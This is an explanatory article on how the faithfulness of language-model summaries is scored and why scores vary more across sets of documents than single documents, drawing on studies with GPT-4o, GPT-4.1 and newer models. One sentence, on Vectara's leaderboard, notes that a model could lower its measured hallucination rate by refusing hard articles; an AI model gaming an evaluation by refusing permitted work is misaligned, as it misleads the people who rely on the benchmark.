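# Why the Faithfulness of Language-Model Summaries Varies More for Sets of Documents than for Single Documents

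## What a faithful summary is and how it is scored

Text summarisation means writing a shorter version of a text that keeps its important content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a lot of it. In single-document summarisation, a model condenses one text, often a long one such as a research article, report or book. In multi-document summarisation, it writes one summary of several texts, such as ten news articles about the same event. Both kinds of summary can contain statements that the source does not support, and researchers have built tests to measure how often this happens. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) used such a test on several models and found that their scores were close together for single documents but much further apart for sets of documents. They suspected that the cause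 was synthesis, the need to state things that follow only from combining several documents. Whether they were right depends largely on what the scores measure.

### Faithfulness, factuality and coverage

A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. Content that the source does not support is hallucination. Suppose the source is this invented notice:

> A clinic in Lyon gave an experimental malaria vaccine to 200 adults. Twelve of them developed a fever. None needed hospital treatment.

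A summary might contain the sentence "6% of the adults developed a fever." The notice gives no percentages, but 12 out of 200 is 6%, so the notice supports the sentence. "Twenty adults developed a fever" contradicts the notice. "Mosquitoes spread malaria" is true, but nothing in the notice supports it.

These distinctions follow Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They say a summary contains a hallucination if any stretch of words in it lacks support in the document, though they exempt paraphrase and anything a reader can infer. They call a hallucination intrinsic when it distorts material from the document, like the twenty fevers, and extrinsic when it brings in material from elsewhere, like the mosquitoes. In one of their real cases, a BBC article described the selection of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London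 without giving the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added that the election was in 2016, but named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist.

Researchers disagree about how to treat true statements that a summary adds to its source. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, although more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their own data, which came from systems far weaker than today's, were false. FaithBench, a collection of annotated summaries described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), has a separate label, "benign", for content that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate, is stricter and instructs them not to use their own knowledge at all. Wan and colleagues also checked summaries against the source documents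 alone, so the mosquito sentence would lower a score in their comparison.

Factuality is truth about the world, whatever the source contains. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates it from hallucination by what the text is checked against. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but has still hallucinated. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong, as it would be if the clinic in Lyon had miscounted its fevers and the summary repeated the number.

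Coverage is the share of the important source content that a summary includes. The summary "A clinic in Lyon tested a malaria vaccine" is perfectly faithful but leaves out the fevers. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) scores the two properties separately and calls coverage "completeness". In its example, a three-sentence summary has only one correct sentence but includes three of the four key facts, so it scores 33% for faithfulness and 75% for completeness. In the English-language tests in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 2 had nearly equal faithfulness, 86.2% and 87.0%, but their completeness was 54.8% and 37.1%.

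The two properties are easy to confuse when there are several documents. Wan and colleagues imagine five documents with nothing in common and a five-sentence summary that takes one sentence faithfully from each. The summary scores 20% when checked against any single document, because the other four sentences come from the other documents, but it is entirely faithful to the set.

### What the model receives

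A language model reads its input as one sequence of text, so several documents usually go in one after another, with a marker between them, commonly a row of equals signs. *Multi-document Summarization via Deep Learning Techniques*, a survey from 2020, calls this flat concatenation and observes that it turns the multi-document task, to some extent, into a single-document one. If the combined text is longer than the model's context window, the maximum input it can take, Wan and colleagues cut it to fit.

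A single article normally has one author or team, who follow one line of argument and give each fact a main place, such as the number of patients in the methods and the outcome in the results. A set of documents lacks this shared structure, though its format may be nearly the same. Suppose that the notice from Lyon arrives with a newspaper report of fifteen fevers among 210 volunteers and an undated blog post that mentions "about a dozen". The summariser has to work out whether all three describe the same trial, whether the newspaper has later figures or wrong ones, and whether the blog post adds any evidence or merely repeats the notice. A single author would have settled these questions before publication. *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024) lists contradictory, redundant and complementary information among the things to expect more of when there are several inputs.

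Single documents and sets of documents differ in degree. A meeting transcript is a single document, but its many speakers may disagree. Single documents can also contain repetition. Wan and colleagues used ROUGE-1, a standard overlap score, to measure how many words the parts of each input shared. Ten news articles on one event scored 41. The sections of single research articles from the ArXiv collection scored 32, higher than the 24 for a collection of sets of related scientific papers.

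### How researchers score faithfulness

The most direct method is for people to check each sentence of the summary against the source. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, counted a statement as an error if it contradicted the source, or if the source did not state, strongly imply or entail it. They compared two procedures on the same 120 summaries, with three annotators for each: rating the whole summary, and giving separate yes-or-no verdicts on units about the size of a clause. For summaries of short stories, the standard deviation between annotators was 18.5 points out of 100 with whole-summary ratings and 6.8 with the small units. Small units make the work more repeatable, but annotators still disagree. Min and colleagues, who also used three annotators, report an agreement of 0.58 on faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.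 Human evaluation is also expensive. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long model-written summaries.

Most large comparisons therefore use an entailment checker, a model that predicts whether a text supports a given sentence. Wan and colleagues used one called *MiniCheck* (2024) for their main results. It scores each sentence against a document, and by default the sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. This can be difficult to assess because one sentence may contain several facts. In an example from the *MiniCheck* paper, a summary sentence reports that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree." In the source interview, the expert agrees about weather and disputes only the claim about labour, so the sentence as a whole is unsupported. *MiniCheck*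 also assumes that a single document is enough to verify each claim, which suits summaries of one article better than summaries whose sentences draw on several.

The method is still in use with newer models. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, applied another checker to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score was the fraction of sentences whose probability of entailment exceeded 0.5.

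A general language model can also act as judge. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source and the summary and had it assign each summary sentence one of nine labels: seven specific kinds of error, "other error" or "no error", each with a short reason. Measured against human verdicts, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty sentences and on sound ones) was 86.4%. Judges can instead grade a summary as a whole. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people and judge models both rated summaries on scales for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness. Such grades can rank two summaries but don't locate the errors in them. A judge's value also depends on how closely it agrees with people. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to publish the judge's version, its prompts and its agreement with human experts in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, their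 reporting checklist for medical studies.

Sentence verdicts from any of these methods can go into the same simple formula, which Song and colleagues use:

**faithfulness = number of supported sentences ÷ number of all sentences**

Here is a five-sentence summary of the notice from Lyon.

| Summary sentence | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|
| A clinic in Lyon tested a malaria vaccine. | Yes |
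| It gave the vaccine to 200 adults. | Yes |
| Twenty adults developed a fever. | No, the notice has twelve |
| Mosquitoes spread malaria. | No, the notice does not mention this |
| Nobody needed hospital treatment. | Yes |

Three of the five sentences have support, so the summary's score is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. A model's score on a task is the average score of all its summaries.

Under a stricter rule, the same summary would score zero, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give the example of a three-sentence summary with one error, which scores 0.67 by averaging and 0 by the strict rule. Many benchmarks nominally use the strict rule and collect one human label per summary. Zhang and colleagues found signs that annotators do not really apply it. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of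 the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule with all five judge models they tried. On the other two, this was true with three of the five models.

The choice of unit can greatly change a published figure. Suppose ten summaries of ten sentences each contain ten unsupported sentences in total. If each summary has one, 10% of the sentences and 100% of the summaries are unfaithful. If all ten are in one summary, both figures are 10%. Such differences help explain the wide range of hallucination rates in medical summarisation, which a review cited by Khoruzhaya and colleagues puts at 1.47% to 61.6%. Williams notes that the lower figure comes from a count of individual sentences. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average up to 75% of the content of multi-document summaries was hallucinated, but this does not show how many summaries contained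 an error. Vectara counts whole summaries and excludes refusals, which it reports separately because a model could otherwise improve its rate by refusing hard articles.

### Averages and spreads

An average error rate describes how often a model makes errors across a collection of tasks. The spread describes how far apart its scores on those tasks are. Either can change without the other, as in these invented faithfulness scores for one model.

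| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 85% | 86% | 85% | 2 points |
| Group B | 70% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 25 points |

The average error rate is 15% in both groups. On a new task resembling those in group A, we can expect a score near 85%. The average is a poor forecast for a task resembling those in group B, because one task in that group has an error rate six times that of another. The claim that faithfulness *varies* more for sets of documents is about the last column, and it could be true even if models were equally faithful on average to sets and to single documents.

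Group A and group B differ in their spread across tasks, which is the gap between the same model's highest and lowest scores on different kinds of material. Spread is a rather crude measure because adding a task to a group can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a group of three tasks is more likely to show a large spread than a group of two.

A spread across models is the difference in scores between systems that summarize the same material. When Vectara introduced its current test of more than 7,700 articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. That gap of about ten points reflects the choice of model and would remain if every article were equally difficult.

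The third spread comes from changing only the order of the documents, while the model and the documents stay the same. Wan and colleagues measure it as sensitivity, the largest difference between the score for the original order and the score for any rearrangement. If a set of documents scores 80% in its original order and 78%, 74% and 83% in three others, the sensitivity is 6 points, from 80 down to 74. The best and worst orders differ by 9 points, so sensitivity can understate how much the order matters.

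## Scores for single long documents and for sets of documents

Wan and colleagues gave the October 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o five summarisation tasks, two using single research articles and three using sets of documents. Each score is the average share of summary sentences for which *MiniCheck* found support in at least one document. For single articles, each section counts as a document.

| Task | What the model summarises | Average input | Faithfulness |
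|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | One medical research article | 2,850 words | 91.3% |
| ArXiv | One scientific research article | 5,826 words | 91.3% |
| MultiXScience | Five abstracts of related scientific papers | 805 words | 70.1% |
| MultiNews | Five related news articles | 4,926 words | 92.2% |
| SummHay | 100 synthetic documents, in answer to a query | 87,913 words | 73.5% |

These scores are for documents in their original order. For every task except SummHay, the researchers drew 100 examples at random and asked for a summary of each in five to ten sentences. For SummHay, they reused summaries published with the test, because new ones would have cost too much.

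The two single-article tasks both score 91.3%, so their range and standard deviation are zero. The exact tie is partly luck, since the two scores differed by up to 1.2 points when the sections came in other orders. The three scores for sets of documents have a mean of 78.6%, a range of 22.1 points and a standard deviation of 11.9 points.

A sample of 100 summaries is fairly small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between MultiNews and MultiXScience. The standard error of the difference would be largest if every summary were either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. Even then it would be about 5.3 points, and the actual difference is four times as large.

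GPT-4o scores higher on MultiNews than on any of the other four tasks, so it does not always do worse on sets of documents. Nearly all of the spread in its scores for sets comes from the gap between MultiNews and the other two multi-document tasks, which are only 3.4 points apart. Without MultiNews, scores for sets of documents would have varied almost as little as scores for single articles, but would have been about 20 points lower.

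### What the claim about variance refers to

Wan and colleagues remark in an appendix that scores vary more for sets, but the remark concerns a different group of results. They had several models summarise the same material and drew a curve for each model on each task, showing how faithful the summaries were to the first document, the second and so on. They write that single-document tasks show "more consistent model behavior and lower variance". They give no variance figures for either group, and it isn't clear whether they mean the height of the curves, their shape or the distance between models. Even on single ArXiv articles, the two Mixtral models favoured the opening sections more strongly than the other models did. GPT-4o's overall scores fit the remark, but Wan and colleagues don't cite them as evidence for it.

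In the appendix, the researchers suggest input length and synthesis as reasons for the variance. They use input length mainly to explain why the curves have different shapes. They present synthesis as a hypothesis but do not test it.

Their discussion of DiverseSumm, a dataset with ten news articles about each event, complicates the idea. The curve for DiverseSumm was closer to a straight line than the U-shape they saw on most other tasks. They attribute this partly to the prompt, which explicitly asked for synthesis and so helped the models focus on different parts of the input. The appendix thus treats synthesis as a source of variability, while the main text treats it as a help. Both could be true, because a request to combine articles might spread a model's attention more evenly and still lead it to write sentences that are harder to support. DiverseSumm has no score in the table above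 because the experiment that produced those scores required human reference summaries, which DiverseSumm lacks.

### Input length

Length alone cannot explain the results, because MultiXScience has the worst score even though its inputs are by far the shortest. The three tasks with inputs of roughly 3,000 to 6,000 words score between 91.3% and 92.2%, whether the input is one article or five.

The amount of compression does not explain the low score either. MultiXScience required the least condensing of these tasks, yet its summaries had the most unsupported sentences. Its average summary has 186 words for an input of 805, a ratio of about one to four, compared with about one to 23 for MultiNews and one to 32 for ArXiv.

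Length may well matter for SummHay, whose inputs are 15 times as long as ArXiv's. But SummHay also has 20 times as many documents as the other sets, its documents are synthetic, and its summaries have to answer a query, so one score is not enough to separate these influences.

### How alike the tasks are

The zero spread for single articles is weak evidence that scores for single documents are consistent in general, because the two scores are for nearly the same task and should be close. ArXiv and PubMed come from the same 2018 dataset paper, and both consist of research articles with conventional sections. The prompts were identical except that one asked for six sentences and the other for seven.

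The multi-document tasks have much less in common. News articles about the same event repeat each other, while five abstracts may describe five separate studies. SummHay adds a query and far more text. Scores on these three tasks could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the number of documents.

Wan and colleagues had more varied single documents available. To test the faithfulness checkers, they collected existing summaries of government reports, meeting transcripts and short stories, along with human judgments of those summaries. But they did not have GPT-4o summarise these sources for the main comparison, so that comparison does not show whether its summaries of meeting transcripts would also have scored 91%.

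MultiXScience is also scientific, but its score is 21.2 points below those of the two article collections, so the difference between science and news is not the whole explanation. Either GPT-4o summarizes five abstracts less faithfully than five sections of one article, or the checker has more trouble with sentences about the abstracts.

### Eight datasets with GPT-4.1

Faithfulness scores for single documents look much less consistent across a wider selection of datasets. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 summarise 100 examples from each of eight datasets, using the same plain prompt. One of their faithfulness measures was AlignScore, a model trained to measure how well the information in two texts agrees. Input lengths here are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

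| Dataset | Source | Average input | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow | One how-to article | 608 tokens | 93.8 |
| SAMSum | One messenger conversation | 101 tokens | 86.8 |
| ArXiv | One scientific paper | 6,514 tokens | 83.5 |
| Reddit | One informal post | 461 tokens | 56.3 |
| CNN/DM | One news article | 717 tokens | 45.6 |
| BookSum | One passage from a novel, such as a chapter | 3,524 tokens | 72.4 |
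| SciGen | One table from a scientific paper | 217 tokens | 98.4 |
| Multi-News | Several related news articles | 2,098 tokens | 40.7 |

The scores above correct an apparent mistake in the published table. Under the printed headings, GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt scores 40.7 on WikiHow, 86.8 on Multi-News and 98.4 on BookSum. In the next row, the same model with a different prompt scores 94.2 on WikiHow and 39.8 on Multi-News. The paper's text also gives SciGen scores of 98 to 100 for all methods, but the table shows 93.8 for the plain prompt. These discrepancies would disappear if the plain-prompt scores were listed alphabetically by dataset, from ArXiv to WikiHow, instead of in the order of the headings.

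Yuan and Zhang classify the first five datasets in the table as single-document summarisation. Scores on these datasets have a range of 48 points and a standard deviation of 21. The range would still be 43 points under the printed headings. With the corrected order, GPT-5, a newer model in the same study, has a range of 57 points on the same five datasets. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the eight datasets, and the table of those results shows no sign of a mix-up. With its internal reasoning switched off, Gemini scored 49.2 on CNN/DM and 87.8 on ArXiv. More than one model therefore shows wide differences between kinds of single document.

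Some of this spread comes from AlignScore itself. In one variant, GPT-4.1 wrote several candidate summaries and a judge model picked the best. If the columns are read the same way as before, the AlignScore on ArXiv fell from 83.5 with the plain prompt to 6.4 with this method. Human raters found the two almost equally faithful, giving the plain summaries 4.15 out of 5 and the selected ones 4.20. They also rated the plain summaries of SciGen tables at 3.90, below those of ArXiv papers and WikiHow articles, although SciGen has the highest AlignScore.

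The study's other faithfulness checker, SummaC, tests whether the source entails each summary sentence. Its scores for the five single-document datasets span a smaller range, 20.3 points, however one reads the columns. This is close to the 22.1 points that Wan and colleagues found for sets, though the two checkers do not share a scale. GPT-4.1's scores on single documents clearly depend on the kind of document.

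The two news datasets allow a more direct comparison because they differ mainly in the number of articles. GPT-4.1 scored 45.6 on single news articles and 40.7 on sets, while GPT-5 scored higher on sets, with 35.3 on single articles and 42.3 on sets. Both gaps are much smaller than the 48-point gap between a news article and a how-to article. When the prompt included two worked examples, both models scored lower on sets than on single articles. GPT-4.1 scored 47.1 on single articles and 18.9 on sets, and GPT-5 scored 62.8 and 50.7.

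News sets also rank very differently in the two studies. MultiNews ranks highest of the five tasks in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, but of the eight datasets here it ranks last by AlignScore and third by SummaC. The inputs were shorter in the later study, so extra length cannot have lowered the score. The models, prompts and examples also differed, but AlignScore and SummaC disagree even on the same summaries. With only one dataset of document sets, the study cannot measure how much faithfulness varies among sets.

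### Summaries of whole novels

A single document can also be far longer than a research article. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested models on 16 recent novels averaging about 101,000 tokens. GPT-4o split each book into passages of up to 4,000 tokens and listed the key facts of each, from its central theme to small details. It then wrote questions about the passages. Half the questions were analytical, about themes and deeper meaning, and half were narrative, about events. Six models each received a whole book and one question at a time and answered with a short summary, producing 4,884 summaries for 814 questions.

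The study's faithfulness scores range from 15.1% to 67.4%, but these extremes come from different models and different subsets of sentences, not from different books. The lowest score is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on narrative questions, and covers only sentences that matched none of the listed key facts. The highest is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, also on narrative questions, and covers sentences that matched small details. With all sentences included, the scores range from 44.6% to 64.2%, reflecting differences between models and between the two kinds of question.

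When models were asked about the same books, the kind of question changed their scores by 0.8 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o scored 64.2% on analytical questions and 61.4% on narrative ones. The smaller GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, scoring 55.1% on analytical questions and 44.6% on narrative ones.

GPT-4o's scores here are nearly 30 points below the 91.3% it achieved on research articles, which are also single documents. Much of this difference may come from the method. A judge model checked each sentence against only the passage that the question came from, not the rest of the novel, so a sentence that correctly mentioned something from a later chapter could count as unfaithful. This would help explain why sentences that matched no key fact had the lowest scores.

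Deng and colleagues had a good reason to check sentences against single passages. GPT-4o's accuracy against expert labels was 91.6% when it was given one passage but only 52.9%, barely better than guessing, when it was given the full book. The low scores for novels are therefore hard to compare with scores for articles, where a checker can search every section for support.

### Newer models on five datasets

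The most recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers ran the models between March and May 2026 on five datasets, one of which consists of sets of documents. For each of 1,820 sources, three annotators saw the source, a human-written summary and the five model summaries, in random order and without labels. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on faithfulness and three other qualities. The study used only annotators who had passed a test of agreement with experts, which 167 of 787 candidates did.

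Human summaries were more faithful than model summaries on every dataset. The table shows the size of this advantage for a subset of 24 sources per dataset. It also shows automatic scores for many more summaries. These scores are averages over four methods that split each summary into small claims and looked for support in the source.

| Dataset | Source | Human advantage in faithfulness (5-point scale) | Average automatic score of the five models | Gap between best and worst model |
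|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | One Chinese web novel | 0.34 | 78.0% | 1.8 points |
| SciNews | One research paper, rewritten for the public | 0.37 | 74.1% | 2.8 points |
| VISTA | One recorded scientific talk | 0.29 | 73.4% | 2.7 points |
| EurLexSum | One EU legal document, in 24 languages | 0.38 | 78.7% | 2.4 points |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | 0.32 | 75.1% | 2.6 points |

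DiverseSumm falls within the range of the single-document sources in every column. Its human advantage is 0.32 points, compared with 0.29 to 0.38 for those sources. The advantage could be similar even if sets were harder for models in general, because people may also find them harder to summarise. The automatic scores make that less likely, since they measure the model summaries directly, and each model's score on DiverseSumm lies between its highest and lowest scores on the four single-document sources.

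The last column shows that the five models are 2.6 points apart on DiverseSumm's sets of news articles and between 1.8 and 2.8 points apart on the single sources. In this study, the models did not differ more from each other on sets of articles, contrary to the suggestion that they behave more consistently with single documents.

Each model's scores vary by 4 to 6 points across the four kinds of single source. This range is wider than the zero points for ArXiv and PubMed but much narrower than the 48 points for GPT-4.1, even though a Chinese novel and an EU regulation have little in common. The change of models may be one reason. Another is probably the automatic check, which averages four methods and judges separate claims instead of sentences.

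Published human summaries may have been in the models' training data, which could have helped the models. The researchers therefore paid people to write new summaries of the 24 sources in each dataset, without AI and with up to two hours per source. The human advantage grew on all five datasets, to 0.38 points on DiverseSumm and to between 0.32 and 0.45 on the others. With so few sources, the small differences between datasets mean little, but the results again show no sign of an unusual problem with sets of documents.

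This is consistent with the low scores on MultiXScience and SummHay. DiverseSumm consists of news articles about a shared event, much like MultiNews, which GPT-4o had already summarised as faithfully as single articles. The results of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* suggest that a set of articles about one event need not be harder to summarise faithfully than a single source. The paper does not test these newer models on abstracts of separate studies or on 100 documents at once, the two kinds of set where GPT-4o did badly.

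Length made more difference than the number of documents in this study. The researchers divided the SciNews papers into three equal groups by length and had the models rate each other's summaries. The human advantage in faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest papers and 0.57 for the longest. This 0.31-point increase, within one dataset of single papers, is over three times the difference between the highest and lowest of the five datasets. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the ratings behind the 0.31 came from models rather than people.

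Models still make plain errors when they summarize single documents. As a demonstration, the researchers asked all five models to write an abstract of the study itself, which was not yet public, and found eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude's abstract named the wrong measure of agreement between annotators and said the paper has eight linguistic metrics instead of seven. GPT's abstract said Claude had the smallest gap to human summaries, but the paper reports that GPT did. None of these errors came from combining documents, though some involved comparing several results within one paper.

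Two more elaborate prompting methods brought small improvements. The chain-of-thought prompt asked a model to list the three to five most important claims in the source, find evidence for each and write the summary from that list. For self-correction, the model drafted a summary, checked it against the source for mistakes and omissions, and revised it. The researchers tested both on 120 sources, 24 from each dataset. Counting ties as half a win, human summaries won 68% of the faithfulness comparisons against model summaries written with the standard prompt, 65% with chain-of-thought and 64% with self-correction. They won 74% when the prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary.

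Yuan and Zhang's chain-of-thought results suggest the opposite. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4.1's average AlignScore from 72.2 to 60.9. But about 84% of that drop comes from ArXiv, where AlignScore and the human raters disagreed sharply about another prompting method, so the human comparisons are better evidence. They appear only as averages over the five datasets, so they don't show whether planning or revision helps more with a set of documents than with a single one.

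## How the scoring method affects the comparison

GPT-4o's summaries of five abstracts scored about 21 points below its summaries of single articles, and part of that gap may come from the scoring. *MiniCheck* compared each summary sentence with one abstract at a time, and a fixed rule combined the separate verdicts into a score. This procedure puts a sentence that draws on two abstracts at a disadvantage, even if the sentence is accurate.

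### Merging the verdicts

Suppose a summary has m sentences, s₁ to sₘ, and the source has n documents, d₁ to dₙ. For every pair, the checker gives a verdict M(dᵢ, sⱼ), which is 1 if document i supports sentence j and 0 if it does not. Wan and colleagues give each sentence its highest verdict over all the documents and then average over the sentences:

**faithfulness = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ M(dᵢ, sⱼ)**

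A sentence counts as faithful if at least one document supports it. This rule keeps coverage out of the score, so a faithful summary of five unrelated documents gets 100% instead of 20%. Each sentence receives its highest verdict across the documents, which amounts to finding the document the sentence is about and checking the sentence against it. The researchers compared this way of matching sentences to documents with SuperPAL, a model trained to align summary sentences with source sentences, and found a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

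The same rule applies to single articles, with sections in place of documents. A summary sentence that combines a number from the methods with one from the results can also fail. But an article often restates its main points in the introduction or conclusion, so one section is more likely to contain all the information in a summary sentence.

### Two ways the rule can fail

Suppose the notice from Lyon, with its 200 adults and twelve fevers, comes with a second invented notice:

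> A hospital in Turin gave the same malaria vaccine to 150 adults. Six of them developed a fever. One needed hospital treatment.

Every sentence in the following summary is true of the two notices.

| Summary sentence | Lyon notice supports it? | Turin notice supports it? | Highest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lyon clinic gave the vaccine to 200 adults. | Yes | No | 1 |
| The Turin hospital gave it to 150 adults. | No | Yes | 1 |
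| One adult in Turin needed hospital treatment. | No | Yes | 1 |
| In both trials, fewer than one adult in ten developed a fever. | No | No | 0 |
| Fevers were more common in Lyon than in Turin. | No | No | 0 |

The summary scores 60%, although it is entirely faithful. Neither notice mentions the other trial, so a strict checker has to reject the last two sentences each time.

The rule can also score a summary too high. Suppose one of five studies of the vaccine found fewer malaria infections and the other four found no difference. A summary that states "The vaccine prevents malaria infections" presents one study's result as the general finding. It still gets full marks, because that study supports it and the other four don't affect the score. The accurate sentence "Only one of the five studies found fewer infections" would score zero, because no single study reports the results of all five.

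Neither example comes from Wan and colleagues. They acknowledge that taking the highest verdict "implicitly assumes" that the documents do not overlap, and they leave open how to determine the number of documents a sentence draws on. The formula implies that the rule can err in both directions, and that it does so on exactly the sentences that combine information from several documents. It does not show how often this happens in real summaries.

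### What happens when a checker sees the source in pieces

The direct evidence for the first kind of failure comes from single documents. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested human-labelled sentences with the version of *MiniCheck* that Wan and colleagues used. They ran it once on the whole source and once on the source cut into pieces of about 500 tokens, keeping the highest verdict from any piece. They identified the sentences most at risk as those for which no single piece contained as many of the sentence's word pairs as the whole source did. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of these sentences went from supported to unsupported when the source was cut into pieces. Fewer than 5% changed in the opposite direction.

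Splitting the source into pieces can considerably change a model's overall score. In one dataset, six models summarized council meetings, and human annotators found between 11.8% and 22.4% of the sentences unsupported, depending on the model. *MiniCheck*'s error estimates were within 4.3 points of the human figure for every model when it used the whole transcript, but 5.2 to 15.1 points too high when the transcript was split. Splitting raised the estimated error rate by 6 to 12 points for the same summaries.

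The damage was greater on WiCE, a dataset of human-written Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. *MiniCheck* wrongly rejected 15.7% of the supported sentences when it had the full source and 35.7% when it had pieces. It wrongly accepted slightly fewer of the unsupported sentences with pieces, 9.8% instead of 13.7%. A checker given less text finds less support for both kinds of sentence.

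These experiments split a continuous text at arbitrary points, whereas a set of abstracts has natural boundaries, and many summary sentences concern only one abstract. On the other hand, a writer can explicitly connect the parts of a single text. Five separate abstracts contain no passage that compares all five studies, so no single passage can support a summary sentence that makes this comparison.

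### Conflicting documents

Showing the checker all the documents at once would help with the sentence about both trials, but it may not be enough for the false consensus. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models claims with evidence and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The claims included 150 from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC for which annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting. The prompt included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side and three examples of the label's use.

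A panel of three models that voted on each claim still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7% of these claims. Four newer models did so individually for 21.3% to 48.0%. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel chose "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

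When asked about the evidence separately, in a fresh conversation, two of the models correctly identified it as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. The models made similar errors when evidence was missing, so the problem may be a general tendency to give a verdict even when the evidence does not support one.

These rates do not translate directly into errors in summary scores. Xu studied fact-checking, and only a wrong "supported" label would cause a false consensus to be scored as faithful, while a wrong "refuted" label would lower the score. Xu also tried to complete an independent check of the "conflicting" labels but failed, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of the evidence.

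### How well the scorers agree with people

Wan and colleagues tested their scorers before using them. They assembled LongFormFact, 1,020 existing summaries from eight datasets with human judgments of faithfulness, and measured each scorer's balanced accuracy, where 50 is chance. The scorers were GPT-4o, which either read the whole input or checked one document at a time, and *MiniCheck*. Both used the highest-verdict rule when they checked documents separately.

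| Dataset | Source | GPT-4o, whole input | GPT-4o, highest verdict | *MiniCheck*, highest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | One medical article | 80.1 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| SQuALITY | One short story | 76.7 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| QMSum | One meeting transcript | 64.3 | 60.7 | 55.7 |
| ChemSumm | One chemistry article | 63.4 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| GovReport | One government report | 61.6 | 60.0 | 55.1 |
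| ArXiv | One scientific article | 57.6 | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| DiverseSumm | Ten news articles | 57.4 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| MultiNews | Several news articles | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 |

Scores on the two sets of news articles are near the bottom. *MiniCheck* averages 66.8 on the six single-document datasets and 53.0 on the two sets, and on DiverseSumm it does no better than chance. GPT-4o, given the whole input, averages 67.3 and 54.8.

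Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring method rather than the number of documents. PubMed and ArXiv both consist of research articles, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on them differs by 22.5 points. PubMed and SQuALITY are the only datasets whose results stay the same regardless of how the scorer's verdicts on sentences are combined into a verdict on the summary. This suggests that the researchers compared individual sentences on those two datasets and whole summaries on the other six. Judging a whole summary is harder because one disputed sentence can decide the outcome. Without PubMed and SQuALITY, *MiniCheck*'s average on single documents falls to 58.2 and GPT-4o's to 61.7. The gap between single documents and sets is then 5 to 7 points, which is small given that MultiNews has only 90 labelled summaries.

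The highest-verdict rule scored best on average, but not on the sets of documents. With *MiniCheck*, it scored 63.3 across all eight datasets, compared with 58.1 for averaging the verdicts over the documents. On MultiNews, averaging the verdicts scored 64.5 and the highest-verdict rule 56.6. On DiverseSumm, the checker's original method of cutting the input into fixed-size pieces scored 55.2 and the highest-verdict rule 49.3. The rule's higher average comes mainly from single articles, especially PubMed, where averaging the verdicts scored only 52.6.

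Low accuracy matters because it flattens real differences. Suppose a checker accepts a share *a* of the sound sentences and a share *b* of the faulty ones. If a share *q* of all sentences is sound, the score is

**score = aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q**

and a − b equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With *MiniCheck*'s 84.8 on PubMed, a − b is about 0.70, so a real drop of 10 points in faithfulness lowers the score by 7. If its 56.6 on MultiNews also held for individual sentences, a − b would be about 0.13 and the same drop would lower the score by only 1.3 points. GPT-4o's 92.2% on MultiNews could then hide a good many errors. But the human ratings in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* do not depend on a checker, and they also put sets of news articles roughly level with single sources, so the high score is probably not just an artefact.

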